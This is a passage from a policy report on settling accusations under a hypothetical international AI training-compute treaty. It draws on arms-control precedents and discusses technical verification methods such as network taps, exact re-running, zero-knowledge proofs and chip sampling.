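Borland has to explain the heat until it produces the schedule and the contract. The presumption then shifts the burden of proof to Aland, which needs evidence that rebuts the explanation to keep the question open. Full immunity would be dangerous, because a state could run a genuine test in May and start training in June under the same excuse.

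### Screening out earthquakes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the most developed system of this kind. Its Protocol, as published by the organization preparing to run the treaty (CTBTO, 2023), provides for an International Data Centre that checks seismic events against standard criteria. The centre screens out those that look natural or fit a man-made cause other than a nuclear explosion. An annex lists measurements the centre may use, including an event's depth and the ratio between two kinds of seismic wave.

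Body waves travel through the Earth's interior, while surface waves travel along its crust. An earthquake usually produces stronger surface waves than an underground explosion with body waves of the same strength. The centre therefore subtracts the surface-wave magnitude from the body-wave magnitude, adds a margin for measurement error, and screens the event out if the result is below 0.64.

*Seismic source characterization and screening for three mining events* (Alvizuri, Kvaerna and Dando, 2023) shows how unevenly this screening works. The centre screened out an event at a Russian mine near the sites of old Soviet nuclear explosions, which had magnitudes of 4.0 and 3.6, a difference of 0.4. An event at a Swedish iron mine failed the test, so it remained a possible explosion. For an event at a limestone mine in Tennessee, the centre recorded insufficient data because the network had no surface-wave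 magnitude.

Villagrán, Mialle and Graham report in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB* that the centre typically screens out about 32% of the events in its reviewed bulletin. Another 35% are below magnitude 3.5, too small for the criteria to apply, and 19% have too little data. The remaining 14% are tested but not screened out. The bulletin contains about 36,000 events a year, so roughly 5,000 a year stay on the list as possible explosions, almost all of them innocent.

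The centre could clear more events if it accepted more risk. It computes another score from regional seismic waves but does not use it, because a working group concluded that the score might screen out a real explosion. That caution is sensible, since even the main criterion is imperfect. According to *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion*, North Korea's first three announced nuclear tests produced stronger surface waves than other explosions of similar size, which made them look more like earthquakes.

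The treaty also gives screening little legal effect. The Protocol leaves the final judgment about any event to each state, and a state may ask the centre to apply that state's own criteria. Governments seem to prefer the unscreened data. Villagrán and colleagues count 117 subscriptions to the full bulletin and 15 to the screened one.

In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of secretly testing nuclear weapons. Officials pointed to an event near China's Lop Nur test site on June 22, 2020, which fell in the gap below magnitude 3.5. DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw put the magnitude at 2.75 and saw "very little possibility" of anything but an explosion, according to Connecticut Public's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Robert Floyd, the head of the test ban organization, said in a CTBTO (2026) statement that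 its stations had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and these events were far too small for it to determine their cause.

China called the charge a pretext for new American tests. Donald Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing, and *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that DiNanno mentioned this announcement immediately before making the charge. But the State Department had already raised concerns about Chinese testing in 2019, and China has visibly expanded its test site. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. The test ban treaty would allow an inspection in such a case, but it is not in force.

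### Permitted purposes for chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention builds innocent explanations into its definition of a weapon. Under Article II, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*, toxic chemicals count as weapons unless a state intends them for "purposes not prohibited" and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

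Inspectors can't observe a laboratory's purpose directly, but they can check whether the quantities it holds fit the purpose it claims. A laboratory that studies antidotes to nerve agents may need a few grams of the agents, but that research wouldn't explain tonnes of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention also caps each state's total holdings of the most dangerous chemicals at one tonne, even for permitted purposes.

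Law enforcement has been a harder category because the Convention does not spell out which chemicals police may use. In October 2002, Russian forces ended a siege at a Moscow theater by pumping in an opioid-based gas, and more than 120 hostages died. States argued for years over whether the category covered such chemicals, and in 2021 the Convention's members decided that it did not include spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system.

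The test of types and quantities would suit AI well. If Borland said that 50,000 busy chips were running a chatbot with a few thousand users, the type of activity would be plausible but the number of chips would not.

### Natural outbreaks of disease

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and in the 1990s its members tried to negotiate a protocol that would add them. The protocol had to account for natural epidemics, which can resemble an attack or a leak from a secret laboratory. Under a draft from January 1999, natural outbreaks were not a compliance concern. A later version required any state requesting an investigation to supply detailed evidence that the outbreak was not natural.

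This presumption would have protected the accused state before it had explained anything. Supporters also expected prompt investigations to discourage unfounded accusations. But the best evidence about an outbreak is in the hospitals and laboratories of the country where it happened, so an honest accuser might not be able to get enough of it to start an inquiry.

The 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk had already shown that a false natural explanation can be convincing. At least 66 people died, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found this plausible. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin acknowledged a military cause. Meselson and his colleagues then mapped the cases and found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory on a single day. Animals had died farther along the same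 line, and contaminated meat would not have produced that pattern. States that agreed on a category for natural outbreaks could have listed such a map as defeating evidence, but investigators would have needed access to the city to draw one.

The protocol's outbreak rules never took effect. Tibor Tóth, who chaired the talks, announced a 210-page compromise text in March 2001 (Rissanen, 2001, *Chair's "Composite Text" for BWC Protocol Out*). The United States rejected it that summer. According to Dando and Whitby (2025), the American negotiator Donald Mahley argued that the draft would not improve verification and would do little to deter violators. Wasil and colleagues also mention American worries about companies' secrets, which would arise again with AI laboratories.

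### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal poisons in Southeast Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance, after which people vomited, bled and died. Haig's physical evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia on which a laboratory had found trichothecenes, toxins that some molds produce. American officials later reported finding the toxins in a few more samples, including blood and urine from people who said they had survived attacks.

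Other scientists noticed that the yellow spots were largely pollen. Meselson and several colleagues proposed that the spots were bee droppings. The pollen grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested their contents. Giant Asian honeybees also leave their nests in large groups and defecate together, which produces a shower of yellow spots. The researchers experienced one of these showers in Thailand in 1984. Chinese scientists had reached the same conclusion about a yellow rain in Jiangsu province in 1976.

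The evidence that the spots were bee droppings is strong. The evidence for the toxins weakened when British and American military laboratories tested many more samples and found no toxins. But bee droppings don't explain why people fell ill. Defenders of the charge still rely on the refugees' accounts and the medical samples, while critics attribute the illnesses to ordinary disease and other effects of war. The United States has never withdrawn the accusation.

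The two sides had no agreed test for deciding between their explanations. When scientists found pollen, some American officials suggested that the attackers had mixed it in deliberately, so a finding that seemed to support the bee explanation no longer counted against the charge. UN investigators could not enter Laos or Cambodia, and their findings were inconclusive.

A category agreed in 1980 might have required fresh samples, divided among laboratories in different countries, and comparison samples from villages that had reported no attack. The spots would have been presumed natural if the samples contained hollow pollen and no toxin. That presumption would have ended if two laboratories confirmed toxin only in samples from the reported attack areas. Such a test could probably have settled within months whether the spots were natural. The illnesses would have needed a separate inquiry,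 with doctors examining patients soon after an alleged attack.

### A list for AI

The table below is a hypothetical example constructed for this report. It assumes that an accused state names its explanation within three days, the limit the test ban treaty sets for answering a request for clarification, and then has longer to produce records. Each explanation creates a presumption of innocence that lasts six months unless defeating evidence appears, except that the presumption for equipment testing ends with the test.

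| Innocent activity | Sign it explains | Supporting evidence | Defeating evidence | Time for records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial inference | Months of heavy power use | Customer use that accounts for nearly all chip time | Training traffic between machines; too few customers for the chips | 14 days |
| Permitted fine-tuning | A detector flags training | Job logs with a total below the threshold | Several jobs that build one model and together exceed the threshold | 14 days |
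| Scientific computing | Steady load and heavy traffic between machines | Project records; a repeat run with the same power pattern | A repeat run that doesn't match; chips unsuited to the program | 21 days |
| Cryptocurrency mining | Steady load and no customers | Mining income in proportion to power use; a visit that finds mining machines | AI chips on site; income too low for the power used | 7 days |
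| Equipment testing | Heat before any declared chips arrive | Test schedule and heater hire contract | Heat after the end date; working servers | 7 days |
| Idle or stockpiled chips | Purchases far above visible use | A count of serial numbers, with a random sample switched on | Missing chips or dummy machines | 14 days |
| Re-export | Chips sold to a state but not found there | Import records and a visit in the next country | A recipient without the chips; the same serial numbers elsewhere | 30 days |

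Some innocent explanations are much easier to check than others. A claim of Bitcoin mining is easy to check because miners use specialized machines that can't train AI models and collect their income on a public ledger. A claim of re-export is much harder to check because the proof may be in a country that has not joined the agreement.

Scientific computing is an intermediate case. Many simulations need high-precision arithmetic that some new AI chips perform slowly, so finding those chips where a state claims to run such simulations would be a reason for doubt. But a laboratory may have bought general-purpose machines for both simulations and AI.

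An activity should not count as a violation just because it is missing from the list. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a catch-all for "other peaceful purposes", and an AI list would need one too. A state that relied on the catch-all would get no automatic presumption in its favor and would have to persuade the other side that its activity was innocent.

### One suspicion, start to finish

Suppose Aland asks about Borland's undeclared data center, where ten thousand chips have been busy for six weeks. Within three days, Borland replies that the chips are running inference for a commercial coding assistant and names the company that operates it. Borland then has until the fourteenth day to produce records.

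Ten thousand chips running for 42 days provide about 10.1 million chip-hours. At the speed assumed for the reference rule, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 690,000 chip-hours, or 7% of the total. Borland therefore has to account for more than 93% of the chips' time. Its records attribute 9.6 million chip-hours to customers, which leaves 480,000 for idle time and fine-tuning. Even if the company had used all of that to train a single model, the run would have reached only about 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

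The records could be false, so after receiving them, inspectors choose some hours at random and compare customer use with the network logs. A secret training run that took over the whole site would last just under three days, about 7% of the six-week period. A sample of 20 hours would have a 76% chance of including at least one hour of the run, and a sample of 60 would have a 99% chance. If the company had instead trained on 7% of the chips throughout the period, every sampled hour would contain some training, but the discrepancy in each would be small and easier to miss.

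If the inspectors find no discrepancy by the twenty-eighth day, the presumption applies and Aland closes the question in writing. If they find training traffic, Borland loses the presumption and an ordinary inquiry follows. The traffic alone would not prove a breach, because the training might have been fine-tuning that the treaty permits.

Aland's government could still announce a violation on the twenty-ninth day. But other governments would know which evidence Aland had agreed to accept and could ask why it had not been enough. The list would therefore raise r, the chance of a timely refutation. The gain would be small if the audience had already made up its mind, as it had over Iraq's aluminum tubes.

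### Would the list help cheats?

The main objection is that a state planning to cheat could use a published list to choose its cover story. There is a precedent in nuclear testing, where a state that knows the monitoring network's limits can muffle a test in an underground cavity, as American officials say China did in 2020. Liang cites a National Academies study that estimated muffling could reduce a test's apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock and up to 70 in salt.

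The list would give cheaters few new cover stories, because any government hiding a training run would think of calling it inference, with or without a treaty. The list also requires evidence, some of which is hard to fake. A government pretending to run a coding assistant would need customers, payments and network traffic that matched one another for months.

A state could get around this by running a real coding assistant and using it to hide training. In the example, 480,000 chip-hours remained unexplained at one site. Two sites with that much unexplained time could together perform about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well above the threshold. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the unexplained time across all of a state's sites. With hundreds of sites, the total would exceed the threshold even if the state were complying.

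The list could also let more cheats through while clearing more innocent states. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 31 honest sites and one cheat. Suppose, with invented figures, that the list raised the share of honest sites able to clear themselves from 50% to 90%, but also raised the cheat's chance of doing so from 10% to 30%.

| | Without a list | With a list |
|---|---|---|
| Honest sites still under suspicion | About 16 | About 3 |
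| Chance that a site still under suspicion is the cheat | 5% | 18% |
| Chance that the cheat clears itself | 10% | 30% |

The list saves inspectors about a dozen visits. If they use those visits to check randomly chosen sites already cleared under the list, and each visit is certain to expose a cheat, the chance of missing the cheat falls from 30% to about 17%, which is still worse than 10%. Whether the list is worth adopting depends on how much harm false suspicion does compared with a missed violation, and on how hard the supporting evidence is to fake. The test ban's experts faced a similar choice over the regional score and preferred to leave more innocent events unexplained.

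Parties can make deception harder by publishing the categories but not the details of each check. Borland would know that inspectors compare billing with network traffic, but not which hours or machines they will choose. However, an accuser acting in bad faith could claim that a secret check had failed, so the inspectors would have to disclose the details after each case.

### Would the list go out of date?

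AI may also change faster than diplomats can revise a list. The fine-tuning row, for example, depends on training being done in separate jobs, which continuous training would replace. Harack and colleagues design their verification schemes to work even if algorithms improve quickly and developers can train across many sites with little loss of efficiency. A list of explanations should also keep working when the technology changes, and the fine-tuning row probably would not.

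A treaty could define activities by purpose. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) attributes the Biological Weapons Convention's resilience to this approach. The Convention bans hostile purposes rather than listing particular germs or techniques, so it covers gene editing and AI-designed pathogens, which its drafters could not have foreseen. But a broad definition of purpose doesn't specify what inspectors should measure. An AI agreement could keep general categories in the main text and put the evidence for each in a technical annex that is easier to change.

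The test ban treaty has a slower and a faster procedure of this kind. An ordinary amendment needs a special conference at which no state votes against it. Technical changes to the screening annex can go through without a conference if no state objects. The faster procedure still allows up to 60 days for evaluation, 90 for a recommendation and 90 for objections, followed by a standard wait of 180 days. A change that no state opposes could therefore take 14 months, while the record for power at a single AI site has been doubling every ten months.

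An AI annex could use shorter deadlines and make each entry expire after a year unless the parties renewed it. Expiry would stop cheats from relying on an outdated test, but it would also make it easy for a government to create a dispute if it wanted one. Aland could refuse to renew the entry for commercial inference and then accuse Borland a week later, when Borland no longer had an agreed way to clear itself. A safer rule would keep the old entry in force for a limited period, perhaps six months, while the parties negotiated a replacement, although a cheat could exploit the outdated test during that time.

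## How could an accused state prove its innocence without revealing secrets?

If monitoring equipment was in place before the accusation, an accused state could prove a good deal about a data center that both sides already know of, while revealing little else. It could not prove that it has no other data centers. In the dispute over Borland's coding assistant, Borland supplied the billing records and network logs, so they were only as believable as Borland. Engineers are trying to give inspectors more reliable evidence without showing them the customers' data or the model.

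### Three claims to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* breaks the problem into claims that a state has to establish separately. For Borland they are:

- The declared chips did the work Borland declared. Site 14 really did run a coding assistant.
- The declared chips did nothing else. Site 14 did not also train a model at night or on a few of its racks.
- Borland has no undeclared chips that could have done the training somewhere else.

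The paper adds the claim that the declared work itself obeys the rules. Under the reference rule, checking this claim means confirming that each undeclared run stayed below the threshold.

Proving one claim does not prove the others. Every customer request at Site 14 could be genuine while a tenth of the chips trained a secret model. A cheat will exploit whichever claim the other side checks least well, so according to the paper, a verification scheme is about as reliable as its weakest part.

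Cryptography helps with the first claim and, combined with physical measurements, with the second, but it cannot establish the third. A cryptographic proof concerns particular data, showing for example that nobody has altered a record since March or that a certain model produced a certain answer. A secret data center gives the other side no data, so every proof about the declared sites would come out the same whether or not the secret one existed. Evidence on the third claim has to come from counting chips, inspecting places and talking to people.

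### From the cable to the verdict

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, describes a system for two states that trust neither each other nor each other's chips. With Borland as the state under inspection and Aland as the inspector, it works as follows:

1. Aland fits a device called a network tap to each cable that connects the chips to the outside world. The tap copies the passing traffic, divides it into batches and computes a hash of each batch. A hash is a short code calculated from the data. The same data always gives the same code, changing one character gives a different code, and nobody can work back from the code to the data.
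2. The tap sends only the hashes to Aland, along an optical fiber. A glass splitter with no electronics in it gives Borland a copy of the signal, so Borland can check that nothing else is leaving.
3. Borland stores the traffic on site, with an index showing which hashes belong to which jobs. The hashes serve as cryptographic commitments, so Borland can no longer change the traffic without being caught.
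4. Weeks or months later, Aland picks some of the hashes at random.
5. Borland copies the matching records, the model and the software settings into a sealed room inside its own data center. The room holds three small groups of computers. Borland trusts one, Aland trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
6. Each group checks the records against the hashes, re-runs the work and compares the result with the recorded output.
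7. If the groups agree, a verdict leaves the room. When everything matches, the verdict is only a list of the hashes that passed.

The order of the steps prevents Borland from tailoring its records to the question, as a sealed declaration would. Aland gets its answer without seeing any of the customers' code.

Designers of nuclear inspections have worked on a similar problem. A system called CIVET analyzed sensor readings from a warhead and showed inspectors only a yes-or-no result. But specialists have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rival states would both trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. His design therefore needs no jointly trusted processor, and both sides have to trust only simple optical parts, such as the splitters, which they can examine under a microscope.

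If Borland can't produce a record that matches its hash, it has failed the check outright. If the re-run gives a different output, Borland may have lied, but it may also have logged a wrong setting or suffered a hardware fault. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every bug as a violation, and that cheats would have little to fear if they could explain away every mismatch as a bug. An accuser looking for a pretext would welcome the stricter approach. Cankaya recommends measuring the ordinary fault rate in tests before the system goes into use, and agreeing in advance how an investigation would proceed.

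Faults can also leak information. A malicious device in the room could send Aland a single yes or no by failing. One such signal would reveal little, but hundreds might reveal something important, so the two states would need to agree on a maximum number of faults.

### How many checks are enough?

Aland does not have to re-run everything. If a share *f* of the records is false and Aland checks *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

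1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose 1% of the records are false and Aland checks 300. The chance that it finds no false records is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so it has about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

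The formula assumes that a check always exposes a false record. It favors the inspector because a state has to pass every check to cheat in secret.

The size of the data center matters under the reference rule, although it is not in the formula, because the rule limits an absolute amount of computation. At Site 14, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use about 7% of the chips' time over six weeks. If Borland had used false records to hide this run, and Aland sampled in proportion to chip time, about 42 checks would give a 95% chance of detection. If the sample had to cover a million chips across Borland, the same run would use 0.07% of the time, and Aland would need about 4,350 checks.

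More checks also produce more false alarms. If one genuine record in a thousand fails its check because of a technical fault, an innocent Borland has a 4% chance of at least one failure in 42 checks and a 99% chance in 4,350.

Sampling supports the first claim, that the recorded work was real. To support the second, Borland also has to account for nearly all its chips' time, as in the earlier calculation for its coding assistant. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the goal is to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

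### What the prototypes can do

Researchers have made the most progress on re-running computations to check them. The obstacle was that chips round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. Two runs of the same model on the same question may therefore differ slightly even if nobody cheats, and a cheat could pass off a false result as a rounding difference.

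Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that this variation is mostly predictable. Repeated runs matched in every digit when they used the same type of chip, the same software and the same batch size (the number of requests the chip handled together). He also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces the results of four Nvidia chip models, including their rounding. It reproduced a complete pass through a 4-billion-parameter language model.

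The rounding errors then become evidence, because a false statement about the hardware or software would usually show up in the digits. The operator has to log the batch size each time, which adds almost no work but can't be done afterward. A few programs for compressed models remain unpredictable, so operators would have to avoid them. The experiments covered inference only, and the emulator was not designed for speed. One expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated that emulating AI chips takes about 10,000 times as much computation as the original work. At that rate, a job that took a chip ten seconds would take 28 hours to check.

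The tap is less developed. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) give a detailed design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, but have tested it only in a software simulation, at about 39 megabits per second. A typical cable at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Programmable network switches have already done part of the tap's job at that speed, and the researchers think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

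They also assume that guards and sensors can stop information from leaving by any other route. If re-running is even slightly inexact, a large cluster's ordinary outputs can carry hidden messages. In the researchers' worst case, an operator could smuggle out an entire large model this way in under three days. The tap and the exact re-run therefore depend on each other.

A tap on the outside cables could also miss a violation of the reference rule. It is good at catching the results of secret work as they leave, but Borland would break the rule as soon as an undeclared run crossed the threshold, even if the finished model never left the building. Cankaya notes that monitoring training requires either a perimeter around the whole cluster or taps on the much busier cables inside it.

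A power probe like Kimpson's can help fill this gap if its reference recordings of approved work are sound. If the recordings omit some approved work, constant false alarms will reveal the omission. But if they include some training, by mistake or by design, the monitor could fail to raise an alarm about later training. Inspectors can check for this fault by running a known training job to see whether the monitor reacts, but in Kimpson's experiments that test did not catch every case. A clean record from such a monitor would therefore be weak evidence of innocence unless both sides had supervised the original recordings.

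No one has built the complete system yet, and Cankaya published his draft partly to invite specialists to find mistakes in it. He hopes the system will cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

### Other ways to check

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the private data behind it. Borland could use one to show that its committed model produced a recorded answer, without bringing the model into a room that contains Aland's computers. This is practical for sampled inference. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, the 42 checks for Site 14 would take one such chip about nine hours. If the model were a hundred times larger, he estimates that each proof would take ten times as long, so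 the checks would take about four days.

Training is much harder to prove, because the proof has to cover every step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a modest image-recognition model. At that speed, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove. The paper's own method avoids the problem by testing the finished model. The developer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how well the committed model does on them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. But this proof doesn't show how much computation went into training the model, so it would not settle a charge under the reference rule.

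A zero-knowledge proof also can't show on its own that the chips were doing the proved work in March. Borland would still need cryptographic commitments made at the time.

Attested chips would keep their own records. A security feature called secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, which could then sign a certificate for each job. These certificates would show most directly what a chip did. Several manufacturers already sell or plan chips with related features, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used some of these features in a trial of confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic.

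A hostile state would be much better at breaking a chip's security than a curious customer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020, and that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024 alone. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after they ship the chips, so the chips may have to be replaced. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China would also have to trust certificates from American chips, or the United States would have to trust certificates from Chinese chips.

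If traffic between groups of chips was limited, as an earlier section described, inspectors only need to confirm that the limits were in place and don't have to read any records.

Managed access means letting inspectors visit a site under rules that allow the host to protect secrets unrelated to compliance. Borland might cover screens, remove customers' names from documents and have its own staff accompany every visitor, as states hosting nuclear inspectors have done for decades. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that such access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Managed access is weaker in a dispute about past conduct, because inspectors see the site as it is on the day they arrive. They can count chips and question employees, but the chips keep no trustworthy record of how they were used.

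| Method | What the inspectors could learn | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps and re-running | The verdict, and whatever escapes through faults | Target below 10% of hardware cost | Parts tested separately; full system on paper |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Little beyond the proved statement | Modest for sampled inference, prohibitive for full training | Prototypes for inference |
| Attested chips | Only the agreed facts, if the security holds | Low where the features exist, very high if chips need replacing | On sale, but probably not secure against a state |
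| Traffic limits | The layout of the network | Slower or restricted services | Small prototype |
| Managed access | Whatever inspectors see and remember | Staff time and interruptions | Available now |

No method is best in every respect. A state that signed the reference rule today would have to rely mainly on inspectors, because nobody has finished developing the equipment that would reveal less.

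### Separating the answer from the secrets

All these methods need a quality that Daley calls "filterability". A monitoring system is filterable if inspectors can learn whether a state is complying without learning its other secrets, and if the state can verify what they collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they see is not enough. Daley wants a technical body to list everything that each monitoring channel can reveal, test how much leaks when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other data, and limit how long anyone may store the results.

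*FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for checking commercial AI services with zero-knowledge proofs, includes a list of this kind. The design lets outsiders see details such as the length and timing of each answer, the dates of model changes and any declared outages. It hides which machine handled a request, which requests that machine handled together, and any running count of requests. If the count were visible, a rival could send one request in the morning and another at night, then subtract one number from the other to learn how much business the service had done that day.

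Even the permitted items could reveal secrets to a rival state. Daley warns that a rival could combine harmless-looking reports with satellite pictures and hiring data, or store the reports and examine them years later with better software. He cites research that reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but considers it unproven that a whole monitoring system could filter out the secrets a hostile government might look for.

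One way a state can exploit leakage is by making repeated accusations. Suppose Borland has declared only a range for the size of a large run, and the sealed room can be used to answer any yes-or-no question about that size. Aland accuses Borland of exceeding some figure, gets an answer, and makes a new accusation with a different figure. If each question halves the remaining range, ten questions narrow it about a thousandfold. Aland then knows almost the exact size of the run, even though every accusation failed.

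The simplest defense is for the treaty to limit the room's output to whether a run crossed the threshold. Random selection also helps, because Aland can't steer its checks toward the laboratory that interests it most. But an honest accuser with a tip about one building needs to check that building, so the treaty could allow a limited number of targeted checks each year. Borland would see each request and could object if the pattern suggested that Aland was looking for secrets.

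Borland might also refuse the test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the other side could then presume a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or that a treaty could make refusal itself a procedural violation. Presuming a violation is risky here because Borland could refuse for lawful reasons if it doubted the seals. Site 14 might serve the army as well as paying customers, and the sealed room would bring computers that Aland controls into contact with Borland's models. Cankaya himself says that leaks of even a few bits from that room could matter, and that there is practically no tolerance for them.

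Treating a refusal as a procedural breach seems fairer. Borland would have to offer another way to verify its compliance, such as a zero-knowledge proof or a visit under managed access, and would face some penalty if it accepted no form of verification. How suspicious a refusal looks should depend on how much the test would reveal. Borland could reasonably refuse a demand to copy the server logs, but it would struggle to explain refusing a test that both sides had helped to design and that it had already passed several times.

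### The same charge, with and without records

Suppose Aland and Borland fitted taps and power probes at Site 14 in January. In late April, Aland announces that the site has run at full power for six weeks and must be training an undeclared model. Both states already hold the hashes for the whole period.

Aland draws 100 records at random, with each record's chance of selection proportional to its chip time. If false records covered a run above the threshold, the sample would have a 99.9% chance of including at least one of them. Borland supplies the matching data to the sealed room within a day. The checks can run in parallel, so they can finish within the week even if the emulator is slow.

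All but one of the 100 records match in every digit. Borland's engineers find that the software logged a batch size of 31 for the remaining record, when the chip had handled 32 requests. With the corrected figure, the re-run matches exactly, which would be very unlikely if the record were false. The verified work leaves too few chip-hours for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, and the power probes show no long stretch of training. The room's report states that Site 14 carried out no undeclared run above the threshold between the stated dates. Aland has learned nothing about the customers, the code or the model.

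Now suppose that Borland behaved the same way but neither side installed anything. Borland offers its server logs. Aland falsely replies that Borland wrote them after the accusation, and Borland can't prove otherwise. Borland then offers to re-run some of the work, but a successful re-run would show only that the model can produce those answers, not that it produced them in March. Because nobody logged the batch sizes, many of the re-runs differ from the original results in the last digits, and Aland announces that Borland has failed its own test.

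Borland still has some evidence. Customers may have kept the answers they received, and banks will have records of payments. Inspectors can count the chips and interview the engineers. This should reassure a government that wants to know the truth, but none of it directly rules out a three-day run on some of the chips. A tap fitted in May can't record what happened in March, so careful inspectors can say only that the evidence favors Borland, and an accuser can describe that as a failure to prove innocence.

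Borland could have strengthened its case without Aland's help by publishing hashes of its logs every day. The hashes would prove that Borland had not written the logs after the accusation, but not that the logs were accurate.

Records made in advance can make an accusation riskier for the accuser by raising the chance that it is refuted. In the earlier example, the accuser gained 6 on average when that chance was 0.1. If committed records raise it to 0.6, the accuser would lose 14 on average. This works only if the audience accepts the verdict, which depends partly on who ordered the test and who announced the result.

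Both governments may be reluctant to pay for the equipment while relations are good. Aland may also want to delay installation if it already suspects that it will want a quarrel later, because a full record could disprove its accusations. The agreement should therefore not take effect for a site until the taps there are working, or should at least require a record of which side delayed the installation.

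### When the charge moves to a hidden site

A determined accuser can accept the verdict on Site 14 and say that the training must have happened somewhere else. Because no such site exists, Borland has no hashes, power readings or logs from it to disprove the claim.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping control of known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect finding hidden chips to become impossible first as the compute threshold falls, because smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to check. Of the 20.2 million frontier chips in the estimate they use, researchers have traced 15.7 million to specific companies. The other 4.5 million belong partly to smaller known firms and partly to unknown owners. Ten thousand chips, about 0.2% of that remainder, could cross the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold in three days.

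Borland can narrow the possibilities for a hidden site by letting Aland inspect a sample of its registered chips. Suppose the register lists a million chips, and Aland picks 300 serial numbers and asks to see them. If inspectors find all 300 and confirm that they are genuine, the sampling formula gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are missing, which could still be almost 10,000 chips. Checking 3,000 would reduce the limit to about 1,000 chips, which would need 29 days to reach the threshold. These checks would not cover smuggled or secretly made chips, which would not be on the register, so Aland would also need to follow samples of new chips from the factory to the scrapyard.

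The people who work on AI projects are another source of evidence. OpenAI's published list of GPT-4 contributors has 287 names, and the paper on Google's Gemini has 1,254. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that inspectors interview such employees, who would also have protected channels for reporting violations. A state could still try to hide a violation by using a small, closely watched team, and the number of people required may fall as AI takes over more of the work.

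A treaty could require an accuser to name a place, a shipment or a set of missing chips before a charge counts as formal. Borland, the accused state, would then have a specific claim to answer. An honest accuser might know that chips had vanished but not where they went, so the rule should accept a list of serial numbers as well as an address. Aland, the accuser, could still hint at secret sites in public, but other governments could see that Aland had never given inspectors anything to check.

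Daley concludes, "We will not prove the negative." He would settle for making serious cheating detectable early enough for the other side to respond. That is easier with a higher compute threshold. Ten thousand hidden chips would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and during that time the site would need electricity, repairs and a staff who kept quiet.

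## Who should settle a technical dispute, and how?

Sealed records can clear an innocent state only if other governments trust whoever announces the result. Aland, the accuser, can maintain its charge whatever the readings show if it interprets them alone, and Borland, the accused, can block a true charge if it has to approve every step. A better arrangement would give the technical question to a panel that both sides chose before the quarrel, and leave governments to decide only how to respond to the panel's published answer. The most detailed draft of an AI agreement includes part of this arrangement.

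### Questions and answers in the MIRI draft

The draft that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025 is stricter than the reference rule. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². An Executive Council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members.

Under Article XI, any party may raise a concern about "ambiguous situations or possible non-compliance". It notifies the suspected state and shares the concern with the Council. That state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the Council may order more documents, hold closed technical sessions or consider an inspection.

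Scher and colleagues adapted this from the Chemical Weapons Convention's Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, which allows ten days for an answer. They cut the limit to five days because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even that may be too long.

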